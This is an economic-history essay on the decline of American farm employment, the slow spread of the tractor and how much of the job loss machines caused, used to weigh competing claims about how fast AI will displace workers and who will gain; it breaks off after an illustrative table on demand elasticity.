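# What the decline of farm labour shows about the speed of AI job displacement and who gains from it

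## What happened to farm work, and which claims about AI does it test?

Farming employed about 41% of American workers in 1900 and 4% in 1970. Economists use the term "structural transformation" for a country's long shift of workers out of farming and into industry and services. People on opposite sides of the debate about AI and jobs now cite the American case, some because most of the workers who left farming found other work, and others because many of them fared badly.

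Displacement means the loss of a person's work because a machine or a new method does it. It need not reduce total employment, since a displaced worker may find another job. A sector can also shrink with little displacement if its older workers retire and their children take up something else. People may leave farm work because the work has gone (push) or because better work is on offer elsewhere (pull).

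### The national series

The standard figures come from the US Department of Agriculture (USDA). The table takes employment and output shares from *The 20th Century Transformation of U.S. Agriculture and Farm Policy* (Dimitri, Effland and Conklin, 2005), and population shares and farm counts from *Milestones in U.S. Farming and Farm Policy* (Effland and Dimitri, 2005).

| | 1900 | 1930 | 1945 | 1970 | 2000–02 |
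|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farming's share of the workforce (%) | 41 | 21.5 | 16 | 4 | 1.9 |
| Agriculture's share of GDP (%) | n/a | 7.7 | 6.8 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| Farm share of the population (%) | 39 | 25 | 17 | 5 | 1 |
| Farms, in millions | 5.7 | 6.3 | 5.9 | 2.9 | 2.1 |
| Acres per farm, on average | 146 | 151 | 195 | 376 | 441 |

Other official series differ slightly but show a decline of the same shape. *Farm Labor, Use of Fertilizer, Farm Expenditures, and Cash Rent*, a chapter of the 1959 Census of Agriculture, puts the 1900 share at 37.5%, down from 71.8% in 1820, though by 1930 it is within a point of the USDA figure. For 1910, the chapter gives 31.0%, while *Farm Labor, Human Capital, and Agricultural Productivity in the United States* (Wang, Hoppe and colleagues, 2022) gives 32.6%.

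Farming's falling share of the labour force does not by itself show when people left farming. From 1910 to 1940, the share fell largely because other employment grew. *Farms and Farm Structure* (2006), by the economic historians Olmstead and Rhode, reports that the farm population stayed between 30.5 and 32.5 million over those years and that the number of farms barely changed. The 1959 census chapter allows a rough check. It counts 11.6 million farm workers in 1910 and 8.8 million in 1940, while the labour force grew from 37 to 52 million. If the number of farm workers had not fallen at all, their share would still have dropped from 31% to about 22%. (It actually dropped to 17%.) Olmstead and Rhode also report a net movement of three quarters of a million people back to farms between 1931 and 1933, during the worst of the Depression.

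The large fall in absolute numbers came later. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that more than 15 million people left the farm sector between 1945 and 1960, and that about 16 million remained in 1960. According to the census chapter, the agricultural labour force fell by more than half between 1940 and 1959, to 4.1 million. Olmstead notes in *Agriculture*, the introduction to the same collection of historical statistics, that more people moved off farms in the 1950s than lived on farms in 2000. Anyone using farming to gauge the speed of job loss therefore has to choose between its share of the workforce, which fell steadily for more than a century, and the headcount, which held up until about 1940 and then collapsed within a generation.

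Employment figures alone can't show how far machines pushed workers off farms and how far other jobs drew them away, and specialists emphasise different causes. The USDA Economic Research Service's *Farm Labor* links the fall in farm employment after 1950 to mechanisation, which reduced the need for workers. Olmstead and Rhode, explaining why farms grew larger, start with the appeal of other occupations to farmers and especially to their children. The table suggests why those occupations appealed to them. In 1930 agriculture had 21.5% of the workforce and 7.7% of GDP, so a farm worker produced, very roughly, a third as much measured output as the average American worker.

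### Who worked on farms

Most farm workers had no employer in the ordinary sense. Family members, including the farmer, made up 75% of farm workers in 1910, and Olmstead and Rhode find that the proportion had changed little by the 1990s. Of the 6.3 million people at work on farms in the week before the 1959 census, 48% ran the farm, 27% were unpaid relatives and 25% were hired hands. On 44% of farms, the operator worked alone. The number of workers also varied by season, from 4.7 million in January 1959 to 7.2 million in June, so any single annual figure for farm jobs is less precise than it looks.

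Much of the decline in farm work cannot have come through layoffs, which matters for the comparison with AI. Between 1950 and 2000, the number of self-employed and family workers fell from 7.60 to 2.06 million, while the number of hired workers fell from 2.33 to 1.13 million, according to the USDA Economic Research Service. Often a family sold the farm, or the children took jobs in town and nobody replaced them. Many families also left farming only in part. About three in ten farmers did some work off the farm in 1930, and by 1970 more than half of farm households had off-farm income, according to Dimitri and colleagues.

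Farmers differed greatly in what they owned. A tenant rented land, for cash or a share of the crop, and usually had some tools or animals. A sharecropper (or cropper) worked a landowner's plot with the owner's tools and animals and received a share of the crop. Census tables count croppers as tenants and each cropper's plot as a separate farm. In *Farm Tenancy Distribution and Trends in the United States*, written in the late 1930s, the USDA economist Howard Turner described cropping as a system of employing labour and remarked that people in cropper districts did not see those plots as farms. The statistics on "farm operators" therefore include a large group whom a landowner could remove, much as an employer can dismiss an employee.

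In 1935, by Turner's figures, 47% of American farmers owned all the land they worked and 42% owned none of it. Tenancy differed greatly between regions. In the Midwestern Corn Belt, tenants ran a larger share of the farms in counties where farms were more valuable, and a young man needed capital of his own to get a lease. Tenant farms in Illinois, Iowa and Nebraska were worth over $10,000 on average in 1935, compared with less than $1,000 in Alabama and Mississippi. Outside the South, renting was also temporary for most tenants, and only 9% of farmers aged 65 or over were still renting in 1930.

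Plains farmers grew grain for sale. Tenants ran more than half of the country's cash-grain farms in 1930, and Turner notes that owners in grain areas commonly rented extra land to enlarge their operations. Machines suited these larger farms, which could spread the fixed cost over more land. Olmstead and Rhode write that combines, which cut and thresh grain in one pass, were uncommon on the Plains before 1918 but harvested about half of the nation's wheat acreage by the late 1930s.

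Cotton farming in the South relied on people with little or no capital. In the Cotton Belt counties, 65% of farmers were tenants in 1935, and 43% of those tenants were croppers. White tenants had outnumbered Black tenants there since the mid-1920s, but Black farmers were far more likely to be croppers and to stay tenants for life. Of Black southern farmers aged 65 or over, 56% were tenants in 1930. Wage labourers ranked below croppers. Gunnar Myrdal's *An American Dilemma* (1944) reports that, excluding unpaid relatives, 13% of Black workers in the southern farm workforce in 1930 were owners or managers, 28% were croppers and 37% were wage labourers. Among white workers, the figures were 42%, 13% and 20%.

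The plantations of the Mississippi Delta were the extreme case of this system. Turner counts 36,343 "farms" in three Delta counties in 1930, of which croppers worked 25,346. Twenty-five plantations had at least a hundred croppers each. If the owner of one of these plantations bought machines and ran it as one unit, the census would record the loss of a hundred farms, although no land had gone out of cultivation.

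Much of the later fall in southern farm numbers was of this sort. The 1964 Census of Agriculture's *Number of Negro and Other Nonwhite Farm Operators, by Regions and States* and the tenure table printed beside it show that between 1935 and 1964 the North lost a little under half of its farms, while the South lost 60%, going from 3.42 to 1.37 million. Southern tenant farms fell from 1.83 million to about 250,000, which accounts for more than three quarters of the region's loss. The decline also differed by race. A USDA table, *Farm operators in the U.S. by race, 1900 to 1997*, shows that between 1920 and 1969 the number of white operators fell by about half, from 5.5 to 2.6 million, while the number of Black operators fell by nine tenths, from 926,000 to 87,000.

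### Four claims about AI

Commentators draw on this history, or on comparisons with it, for four different claims.

One claim is that displacement comes slowly and the economy absorbs the workers. The Economist's *The jobs apocalypse* (May 2026) argues that new technologies have never spread fast enough to put large numbers of people out of work for long. It starts from the economist Robert Gordon's finding that output per person in the world's most advanced economy has never grown faster than about 2.5% a year since 1300, which also limited how fast jobs disappeared. Its main example is farming. Agriculture's share of England's workforce fell from the sixteenth century onward without a sudden collapse, and the American farm workforce took "generations rather than years" to decline after the invention of the modern tractor. The article adds that faster change need not hurt workers. In the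 mid-twentieth century they moved between industries and occupations sometimes at twice today's rate or more, and wages rose. It allows that AI could break the pattern. The first signs would be output per person growing faster than about 2.5% a year, with weak wages, a jump in profits and heavy job losses in many industries.

Bank of America's research team made a similar argument in a report of 28 April 2026, which Lichtenberg (2026) summarised for Fortune in *BofA throws cold water on AI apocalypse panic*. The bank's economists note that 60% of today's jobs did not exist in 1940, and that agriculture fell from roughly 40% of employment to 1% while other work took its place. They expect AI mostly to assist workers, but say that agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, could be more disruptive. They want governments to provide wage insurance and help with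 retraining.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, accepts that account of the past and expects AI to depart from it. In the version of farm history that Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, sets out, machines first make parts of the farmer's job more efficient. Then they take over whole parts, and the farmer does more of what is left; if machines do 90% of the job, a person can do ten times as much of the remaining 10%. Finally machines do nearly everything, farm employment drops steeply, and people move to factories and later to offices. Amodei would "bet pretty strongly against" a repeat, for four reasons:

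- AI is improving much faster than earlier technologies did, and people and labour markets are slow to adjust.
- It covers a very wide range of mental work, perhaps all of it, so it will also be good at the new jobs that would ordinarily replace the old ones. Farmers could move to factory machines because tractors could not run factories.
- It is advancing from the bottom of the ability ladder upward, so it may hit people of lower intellectual ability across all occupations, and retraining would not help them much.
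- Developers find and close its gaps within months, whereas the gaps in older machines left work for people.

Amodei's essay appeared on 26 January 2026. Kahn (2026) noted in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity* that the headlines focused on its forecast that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. That range already allows for slow adoption, which Amodei thinks will "merely buy us time". He concedes that speed alone would make the transition more painful but would not prevent an eventual recovery; the case for lasting harm depends on breadth. He sounded less pessimistic in May, when he cited the Jevons paradox, in which making something cheaper to use can raise the total amount used, as a reason why AI might create more work than it destroys (Fortune, 2026). He still cautioned that AI is moving faster than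 past technologies.

A bleaker claim compares today's workers to farm horses rather than to farmers. American farms in 1900 relied on human and animal labour, and machines replaced much of both. Farmers and their children could do other work, but horses could not, and once tractors did their work more cheaply, no wage was low enough to keep them in it. Dimitri and colleagues put the number of work animals on farms at 21.6 million in 1900 and 3 million in 1960, after which the census stopped counting them. In 1983 the economist Wassily Leontief argued that the role of people in production was bound to shrink as the role of horses had. The parallel did not hold for farmers, but it might hold now if AI is, as Amodei describes it, a "general labor substitute for humans".

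Lastly, some think that institutions decide who gains from any new machine. Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argued in *Power and Progress* (2023) that higher productivity does not raise wages automatically. Whether it does depends on how firms and governments direct a technology, and on whether workers have the power to claim a share of the gains. On AI, Lichtenberg reports Acemoglu's warning that the gains will go to the owners of capital unless the technology creates new labour-intensive tasks on a large scale. Josh Bivens and Ben Zipperer go further in the Economic Policy Institute's *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers* (2024). They blame slow wage growth in recent decades on deliberate policy, such as the erosion of the federal minimum wage, and on the decline of unions, and say technology had little to do with it. They therefore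 propose to respond to AI by strengthening workers' bargaining position. Farming is an earlier case with its own laws, including the Agricultural Adjustment Act of 1933, which paid farmers to take land out of production, and the Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938, which set a national minimum wage but excluded farm workers until Congress amended it in 1966.

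## Why did the tractor take forty years to spread?

The argument that machines displace workers slowly relies heavily on the example of the tractor. *Engines of Growth* (Steckel and White, 2012) reports that about 1,000 gasoline tractors were in use on American farms in 1910. Ten years later fewer than 4% of farms had one, and the share did not pass half until the early 1950s. Economists disagree about why tractors took so long to spread, and some doubt that farmers were slow at all, given what the machines could do and what horses and labour cost.

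### Counting farms or counting horsepower

How long the tractor took to spread depends on how its spread is measured. *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001) compiles the census figures on tractor ownership and estimates how much of the pulling power on farms came from machines.

| | 1920 | 1930 | 1940 | 1950 | 1959–60 | 1969 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farms with a tractor, US (%) | 3.6 | 13.5 | 23.1 | 46.9 | 72.3 | 80.8 |
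| Farms with a tractor, West North Central states (Minnesota and Missouri to the Plains) (%) | 8.4 | 26.5 | 44.7 | 71.8 | 88.0 | 88.0 |
| Farms with a tractor, East South Central states (Kentucky to Alabama and Mississippi) (%) | 0.5 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 18.8 | 47.2 | 70.7 |
| Tractors' share of farm horsepower, US (%) | 10.8 | 40.0 | 64.8 | 87.7 | 96.6 | n/a |

Tractors overtook animals in total horsepower during the 1930s, about fifteen years before most farms had one. A single tractor could pull as much as several horses, and large farms bought them first. In the East South Central states, an extreme case, only 3.6% of farms had a tractor in 1940, but tractors made up 31% of the region's horsepower.

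Horsepower overstates how much farms used tractors, because it measures capacity and counts a tractor in full even if it stood idle while horses weeded the corn. About four fifths of the farms with a tractor in 1940 also kept horses or mules. The share of farms with a tractor understates use, because 24% of farms in 1940 reported neither a tractor nor a work animal, and some of these hired a contractor who had a machine.

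The share of farms with tractors is also misleading for the later years, because the number of farms was falling. Steckel and White count 2.7 million farms with tractors in 1954. By 1969 the share was much higher, at 80.8%, but only about 2.9 million farms were left, so about 2.3 million had tractors. The late rise in the share therefore came more from the disappearance of farms without tractors than from new buyers.

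### What the early tractors could not do

The first machines were of little use to most farmers. Steam traction engines, on sale from the 1870s, weighed over 30,000 pounds, sank into soft ground and sometimes exploded. The gasoline tractors that followed in 1902 were nearly as heavy. Ploughing took more power than any other farm job, about 60% of the year's total for wheat, and White points out in *Economic History of Tractors in the United States* that many farmers kept one or two extra horses just to plough. A tractor that could do nothing else was worth buying only if it cost less than those horses.

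Henry Ford's Fordson, launched in 1917, was the first small tractor to sell in large numbers. In 1922 Ford cut its price from $625 to $395. The Fordson could pull a plough, a harrow or a grain harvester, but it sat too low to drive through growing corn or cotton, where farmers had to weed between the rows several times a season. *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology* (Gross, 2017) cites a 1922 study which found that tractors of this type could do 77% of the field operations for small grains such as wheat but only 38% of those for row crops. A typical corn farm needed five or six horses without a tractor and still needed four to six with one, so a farmer who bought a tractor could sell hardly any horses.

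The solution was a general-purpose tractor, one that could also cultivate between growing rows. International Harvester built 214 prototypes of its Farmall in 1924 and began selling it in 1925. The Farmall stood high off the ground, farmers could set its wheels to the width of the rows, and a rotating shaft (the power take-off) let the engine directly drive the implement behind it. International Harvester's executives had voted in 1921 to stop paying for the project, and only a special fund controlled by the company's president kept it going. Ford, the market leader, had no such project. Deere brought out a rival in 1928 and Allis-Chalmers another in 1930. By Olmstead and Rhode's figures, general-purpose models made up 38% of tractor sales in 1935 and 85% in 1940.

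Other improvements came quickly in those years. Deere's power lift (1927) meant farmers no longer had to raise the implement by hand at every turn. Rubber tyres (1932) let a tractor haul loads and move between scattered fields, and within six years 95% of new tractors had them. In the late 1930s Ford returned to the tractor business with Harry Ferguson's three-point hitch, which kept the plough level on uneven ground.

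Gross uses this history to separate a technology's scope, the range of jobs it works for, from its scale, the share of possible users who have adopted it for those jobs. A diffusion curve combines the two. If limited scope held the tractor back, wheat districts should have adopted it first and corn districts only after the Farmall. Gross tested this on 1,033 Midwestern counties, classified by their 1925 crops so that later crop changes could not distort the result. Between 1925 and 1930, each additional percentage point of farmland in wheat was associated with 0.4 points more growth in the share of farms with tractors, while land in corn made no difference. The pattern reversed between 1930 and 1940.

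The result holds after controlling for farm size, mortgage debt, interest rates, distance from dealers' branches, climate and New Deal spending. The tractors' ages also support it. The 1940 census recorded the age of each farm's newest tractor, and farms in wheat counties tended to have models from before 1930, while those in corn counties tended to have models from after 1935. Mechanical corn harvesters, which needed a tractor to pull them, cannot explain the change, because at most 10% of Iowa farms had one in 1940, when 55% had a tractor.

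Gross also estimates how much the narrow design slowed adoption. If corn counties had adopted tractors as fast as wheat counties did, about 32% of Midwestern farms would have had one in 1930, compared with the actual 26%. By 1940 there would have been almost no difference. The narrow design thus explains about a decade of delay in one region, but not the delay after 1940.

The timing also matters to a comparison with AI. The essay *What steam power and generative AI have in common* likens present AI systems to the steam engine when it was promising but still lacked complementary inventions. It describes the Fordson as general-purpose, which would date the breakthrough to 1917 and leave no reason for Iowa to lag behind Kansas in the 1920s.

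### Rising wages and better machines

Even a tractor that can do every job may be a bad buy where labour is cheap. Suppose a farm has a fixed amount of field work each year and can do it with horses or a tractor. The figures below are illustrative, not historical.

| | Yearly cost apart from labour | Hours of labour | Total cost at 20 cents an hour | Total cost at 40 cents an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
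| Horses | $300 | 1,000 | $500 | $700 |
| Tractor | $450 | 500 | $550 | $650 |

Horses and the tractor cost the same at a wage of 30 cents an hour. Horses are $50 cheaper at 20 cents, and the tractor is $50 cheaper at 40 cents. A farmer would therefore have been right to keep horses at the lower wage and to buy the same tractor at the higher one.

Farm wages did follow roughly this path. Adjusted for inflation, they stayed flat from 1910 to about 1930, fell by half by 1934, and doubled between 1940 and 1950. In *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, Manuelli and Seshadri asked whether wages and better machines could explain the whole history of the tractor's spread without any "frictions", economists' term for obstacles such as scarce credit, poor information or the fact that a farmer can't buy part of a tractor.

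Their model begins with a farmer who can rent land, horses and tractors by the year at market prices. The rent on a horse or a piece of land is what it would cost to buy it now and sell it a year later:

q = p − (1 − d)p′ / (1 + r)

Here p is today's price, p′ next year's price, d the fraction that wears out in a year and r the interest rate. The rent on a tractor must also cover the effect of technical progress. If next year's models will offer more for the money, this year's model will lose resale value even if unused, so its rent must be higher. Farmers therefore have a good reason to wait while tractors are improving fast.

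The model therefore requires a measure of tractor quality, which Manuelli and Seshadri estimated from the prices and features of nearly every tractor model made between 1919 and 1955. Their quality index more than doubled from 1920 to 1955, while the real price of the average tractor rose only modestly, so prices alone don't show most of the improvement.

The next step describes how farms turn inputs into output:

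Y = A · z^0.38 · n^0.42 · a^0.20

In Manuelli and Seshadri's model, farm output depends on power, labour in tasks that need no power, land and general productivity. Power comes from tractor services and horse services, which combine the tractor or horse with its driver's labour. The results depend on how easily a farmer can replace one input with another. This is measured by the elasticity of substitution, the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. Manuelli and Seshadri estimate it at about 5.5 between tractor services and horse services, 1.7 between tractors and labour, and 1.1 between horses and labour. When wages rise, a farmer with horses can therefore do little to save labour, a farmer with a tractor can do more, and switching from horses to a tractor is easy.

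They chose the remaining parameters so that the model matched land's share of output, and the stocks of horses and tractors relative to output, in 1910 and 1960. They also set productivity in each year so that the model's farm output matched actual output, and let the price of land adjust until demand for land equalled supply. Then they fed in the actual prices, wages and interest rates and calculated how many tractors profit-seeking farmers would have used between 1910 and 1960.

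The model closely matches the actual number of tractors, which grew slowly before 1940 and quickly afterwards. If wages are held at their 1910 level, the model falls about 30% short of the actual number in the late 1950s. If tractor quality is held at its 1910 level, the model falls far short, especially after 1940. Farmers appear to have been slow to adopt tractors only if we ignore how much tractors improved between 1910 and 1960.

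This close fit is weaker evidence than it seems. Manuelli and Seshadri estimated the elasticities from the ratio of tractors to horses over the same period they set out to explain, and they fixed the end points in advance. Farm employment is a fairer test because they did not fit the model to it. The correlation between the model's farm employment figures and the recorded ones is 0.73. The model also leaves out wartime limits on production. White notes that the government capped tractor production and rationed the materials for it during the Second World War, just as rising wages were making tractors more attractive. Production did not peak until 1951.

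Gross objects that the model uses a single level of tractor quality for the whole country, although a Fordson was worth a lot to a wheat grower in North Dakota and almost nothing to a corn grower in Iowa. On the illustrative farm, if the owner must still spend $200 a year on horses to cultivate the corn after buying the tractor, the wage at which the tractor is worth buying rises from 30 to 70 cents, even before counting the labour of driving the horses.

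The two accounts conflict less than this suggests. Manuelli and Seshadri take the tractor's improvement as given and say they set aside why it was slow, which is the question Gross addresses. In Gross's account, a firm that makes a more versatile tractor also creates business for implement makers, and since it cannot collect those gains, it invests too little in versatility. Farmers may have chosen sensibly among the tractors on sale while manufacturers took too long to offer a better one.

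### The horses already on the farm

A farmer deciding whether to buy a tractor in 1925 usually already owned horses with years of work left in them, and he could not recover the money spent on raising them. Olmstead and Rhode therefore treat the tractor's spread as a problem of capital replacement, in which farmers keep using old equipment as long as it earns more than its upkeep.

Falling prices for horses and feed slowed the tractor's spread. As farmers adopted tractors, demand for horses fell, but the number of horses could not shrink quickly, so their price dropped. The real value of a mature horse fell by more than half between 1915 and 1925. Feed, the largest expense of keeping horses, also became cheaper, because tractors raised farm output and pushed down crop prices. If cheaper feed and animals cut the yearly cost of the team in the illustrative example from $300 to $250, the wage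 at which the tractor breaks even rises from 30 to 40 cents. Many historians have found only a small difference in cost between horses and tractors in the 1920s and 1930s. Olmstead and Rhode reply that this was temporary, because the price of horses had fallen far enough to keep the existing ones at work.

Breeders had to look further ahead, since a colt born in 1925 would not be ready for full work until about 1928. Olmstead and Rhode find that a lasting 10% fall in the price of a grown horse, relative to the cost of rearing one, reduced the number of colts relative to all horses by 7 to 9%. By the mid-1920s, important breeding states typically had less than a third as many registered stud animals as ten years earlier. The USDA warned in 1931 that farmers were raising only half the colts needed to maintain the stock. The average age of horses and mules rose from about 9 years in 1923 to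 over 12 in 1935.

Within about a decade of the Fordson, most new investment in farm power was going into tractors. From the mid-1920s, animals made up only 15 to 30% of the new power capacity that farmers added each year, except in the worst years of the Depression. The animals, whose number had peaked at 26.7 million in 1918, took far longer to disappear. Many farmers kept their old horses after buying a tractor, some out of attachment, and few of the animals that left farms in 1940 went to slaughter.

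Manuelli and Seshadri disagree with Olmstead and Rhode about how much this mattered. When they hold horse prices at the 1910 level, their model produces almost the same number of tractors, because the price of the animal is a small part of the cost of using it. But that experiment leaves out feed, which is the other half of Olmstead and Rhode's argument. The model is also national, so it could not detect a regional effect, and Olmstead and Rhode thought cheap horses delayed the tractor most in the South.

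Farmers also adjusted by changing the size of their farms. Earlier studies took farm size as fixed when they calculated the smallest farm on which a tractor would pay and asked why so many larger farms had none. In a 1916 survey in Illinois, about a third of the owners who said their tractors were profitable had added land, 120 acres on average. Others did paid work for their neighbours, as the owners of at least 40% of tractors did between 1915 and 1922.

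Olmstead and Rhode used state data from 1920 to 1959 to estimate jointly how farm size and tractor adoption affected each other, and found that each increased the other. But growth in cropland per farm explains only about 8% of the tractor's spread, as measured by the odds that a farm had one. The fall in tractor and fuel costs relative to wages explains another 22%. Most of the rest comes from changes common to the whole country in a given year. Better tractor design is the obvious candidate, but the method cannot distinguish it from other nationwide changes, such as changes in farmers' knowledge of the machines.

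### Credit and risk

The historian Sally Clarke doubts that every farmer who would have gained from a tractor could pay for one, as the explanations so far assume. She calculated that nearly twice as many Corn Belt farmers should have bought tractors in the 1920s as did (Clarke 1991, *New Deal Regulation and the Revolution in American Farm Productivity*). Horses ate what the farm grew, but a tractor needed cash for fuel and often for loan payments, and a fall in crop prices could leave the farmer unable to pay. Credit terms were also poor. In the 1920s only one farm loan in twelve ran for more than ten years (Clarke 1992, *"Innovation" in U.S. Agriculture*), and borrowers paid about 6% interest.

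In 1933 the federal government began to offer cheaper and longer loans through the Farm Credit Administration. It also set a floor under crop prices through the Commodity Credit Corporation, which lent farmers money against their harvest. Even during the Depression, the share of Corn Belt farmers who owned a tractor rose from 25% to 40%, which Clarke attributes to the new loans and price supports.

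Gross gives several reasons to doubt this explanation. Around 1930, about 80% of Midwestern farms had a car but only 25% had a tractor, so many families could afford an expensive machine when they wanted one. Ford and International Harvester both sold tractors on credit. Farmers in the Dakotas led the country in buying tractors during the 1920s, despite a collapse in wheat prices and a wave of foreclosures. The Farmall also reached the Corn Belt in the same decade as the New Deal, so either could explain the rise in ownership there.

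Comparisons between counties are more informative, because New Deal money was spread unevenly. In an early draft of *The New Deal and the Diffusion of Tractors in the 1930s*, Fishback, Kantor and Sorensen (2005) compared the growth in tractor numbers with the federal money each county received. Officials sent more money to places in distress, which could make a simple comparison misleading, so they tried to isolate the part of the spending that reflected politics instead of need. They found that farm loans, relief and public works sped up tractor buying. Payments under the Agricultural Adjustment Act seem to have done so too, but the estimate is less precise.

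Later research also suggests that farmers were short of credit. *The US Farm Credit System and Agricultural Development* (2022) found that counties within 30 kilometres of one of the new federal lending associations earned 7 to 14% more crop revenue per acre than counties more than 60 kilometres away. Because this result is about crop revenue, it is only indirect evidence that a lack of credit slowed the spread of tractors.

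The difference in tractor adoption that Gross found between wheat and corn counties remains after allowing for New Deal spending, so credit cannot replace tractor design as the explanation. Credit probably affected how fast farmers bought once a suitable tractor was on sale. Manuelli and Seshadri's model can reproduce the national adoption curve without a shortage of credit, but it assumes that every farmer could rent a tractor, so it does not rule out this effect.

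### Why the South came last

None of these accounts fully explains the gap between 44.7% and 3.6% of farms in 1940. Part of it was technical, because Southern farms were often small one-mule holdings. White dates the start of the tractor's spread there to 1934, when International Harvester began selling a cheaper model that pulled a single plough. The South also received the horses that other regions no longer wanted. Only 1.3% of farms in the East South Central states had a tractor in 1925, yet horse prices there had already halved since 1920. Olmstead and Rhode found records of Caterpillar dealers in California who accepted horses in part payment for tractors and shipped the horses to the South to keep them off the local market.

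The economic historian Warren Whatley put more weight on how landowners hired labour. Workers still picked cotton by hand, and landowners secured pickers for the autumn by giving sharecroppers a plot for the whole year. A tractor could reduce the work in spring, but it saved the landowner little money because the cropper had already been promised a share of the crop. Whatley concluded that tractors were profitable mainly on large farms worked by wage labourers.

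Gross points to Texas and Oklahoma, where cotton growers could hire migrant workers to pick the crop, so they could mechanise the work before harvest without running short of pickers. In the census region that contains those states, the share of farms with tractors rose from 5.7% to 14.9% during the 1930s. In the East South Central states it rose only from 2.1% to 3.6%. Growers in both regions could buy the same machines for the same crop, so the tractor's limitations alone can't easily explain the difference.

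Lee Alston, another economic historian, thinks the influence ran mostly the other way, from tractors to sharecropping. In Fishback and colleagues' summary of his argument, landowners used sharecropping partly because wage workers needed supervision. Tractors made supervision cheaper, so landowners who bought them had less reason to keep croppers. Under either account, we would expect few tractors where there were many croppers, so a simple correlation cannot show which is right. The contrast with Texas and Oklahoma supports Whatley's account for the years before 1940, when southern landowners could have bought a general-purpose tractor but mostly did not. Alston's may fit better after that, as the share of farms with tractors in the East South Central states rose from 3.6% in 1940 to 47% in 1959. In 1954, about half a million American farms still had two or more work animals and no tractor,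 and according to Steckel and White, 80% of them were in the South.

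## How much of the fall in farm jobs did machines cause?

Tractors account for at least 27% of the fall in American farm employment between 1910 and 1960, according to Olmstead and Rhode, who added up the hours of work that tractors saved. Other estimates are much higher, partly because they include combines, trucks and other machines. But the hours saved don't show how many workers machines forced out, because farmers also bought machines to replace people who had already left for better jobs.

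### Counting the hours

USDA economists estimated that in 1944 the tractor saved farmers 940 million hours of field work compared with 1917–21. Farmers also spent 760 million fewer hours looking after horses and mules. The total of 1.7 billion hours was about 8% of the labour farming required that year.

The USDA made no similar estimate for later years, so Olmstead and Rhode worked one out from the labour used per acre. If farmers had needed as many hours per acre in 1959 as in 1944, the main field crops would have taken 3.67 billion more hours than they did. Of these, 1.55 billion were for work before the harvest and 2.12 billion for the harvest itself. The tractor's share of this saving is hard to determine, because many of the new harvesting machines ran off a tractor's engine or had one built in.

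For their lower estimate, Olmstead and Rhode credited the tractor with 75% of the saving before harvest, or 1.16 billion hours, and with none of the harvest saving. They added the further fall in time spent on horses, which was 683 million hours, and subtracted about 100 million hours of extra work repairing tractors and their equipment. That makes 1.74 billion hours, and 3.44 billion with the savings up to 1944. At 2,000 hours a year, this is the work of 1.72 million people, or 27.3% of the fall in farm employment since 1910. (The employment series they use includes family workers and fell by about 6.3 million.)

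The estimate is low because it assumes a 2,000-hour working year. Farm workers typically worked between 1,640 and 1,790 hours, so the same saving represents more people. In their upper estimate, Olmstead and Rhode attribute to the tractor all of the labour saved in work before harvest and a quarter of the labour saved in harvesting, which raises the figure for 1944–59 to 2.65 billion hours. Neither estimate includes the 1.5 billion hours a year that cars and trucks were saving by 1944, or the 1.1 billion that farmers no longer spent growing feed for work animals.

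The table shows how much these choices matter. The 27% is Olmstead and Rhode's own result, and the other percentages follow from their figures.

| Savings included | Hours saved per year (billions) | Share of the 1910–60 fall in farm employment, at 2,000 hours per worker (%) | The same, at 1,700 hours (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tractor, lower estimate | 3.44 | 27 | 32 |
| Tractor, upper estimate | 4.35 | 35 | 41 |
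| Lower estimate, plus cars, trucks and feed up to 1944 | 6.04 | 48 | 56 |
| All of these, plus every other hour saved on field crops, 1944–59 | 8.55 | 68 | 80 |

The last row probably overstates the effect of machines, since it includes every reduction in hours per acre after 1944, whatever the cause. But it leaves out any labour that cars and trucks saved after that year.

### Farming in 1954 without engines

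Steckel and White asked how many workers American farms would have needed in 1954 if they had still used horses. In their scenario, farmers had the seeds, fertiliser and crop yields of 1954 but no tractors, combines or mechanical pickers. Each acre would have needed about 0.039 workers, the same as in 1909, and 0.068 work animals.

Of every 100 acres planted, about 22 would also have gone to feed the horses and mules, and crops on another 4 would have failed. To produce the crops of 1954, instead of planting 329 million acres, farmers would have needed to plant 432 million, which was more than the country had available. Steckel and White therefore left out crops going into storage and all exports except cotton. Even without those crops, farms would have needed 14.4 million workers, compared with the equivalent of 5.98 million full-time workers they actually had in 1954.

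The gap of 8.4 million is almost five times Olmstead and Rhode's lower figure for the tractor. Part of the difference comes from the combines, pickers and feed, and part from a mismatch in units. Steckel and White count each of the 14.4 million as working 2,000 hours, but their own figures for 1910 imply about 1,860. Correcting for this reduces the gap to about 7.4 million.

The two estimates also measure different things. The United States had 80% more people in 1954 than in 1910, and a horse-powered farm sector would have had to grow to feed them. Many of the 8.4 million jobs in Steckel and White's estimate therefore never existed. The estimate is a good measure of how much labour machines made unnecessary, but it overstates how many workers they displaced.

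Population growth also affects how we should read Olmstead and Rhode's percentages. Farm work took 22.6 billion hours in 1910 and 12.0 billion in 1954. If hours had grown in line with the population, they would have reached about 40 billion. Population growth offset much of the labour saved by machines, better seeds and other improvements, so their contributions could add up to more than 100% of the actual fall in employment.

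### Why higher productivity meant fewer jobs

Farmers who can produce more per worker could, in principle, sell more and keep everyone employed. Whether they do depends on how much more people will buy:

employment growth = output growth − growth in output per worker

output growth = population growth + (income elasticity × growth in income per person) + (price elasticity × rate at which the price falls)

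The income elasticity is the percentage by which purchases rise when income rises by 1%. The price elasticity of demand is the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%, and economists call demand inelastic when this elasticity is below one. These equations are approximations for small yearly changes, and they ignore foreign trade.

The figures in the example below are illustrative, not historical. Output per worker rises by 5% a year and wages by 2%, so the labour cost of each unit falls by 3%, and the price falls by the same percentage. Population grows by 1% and income per person by 2%, and the income elasticity of demand is 0.2.

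| | Inelastic demand (price elasticity 0.2) | Elastic demand (price elasticity 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Output growth from population | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Output growth from higher incomes | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Output growth from the lower price | 0.6% | 4.5% |
| Total output growth | 2.0% | 5.9% |
| Growth in output per worker | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Employment growth | −3.0% | +0.9% |

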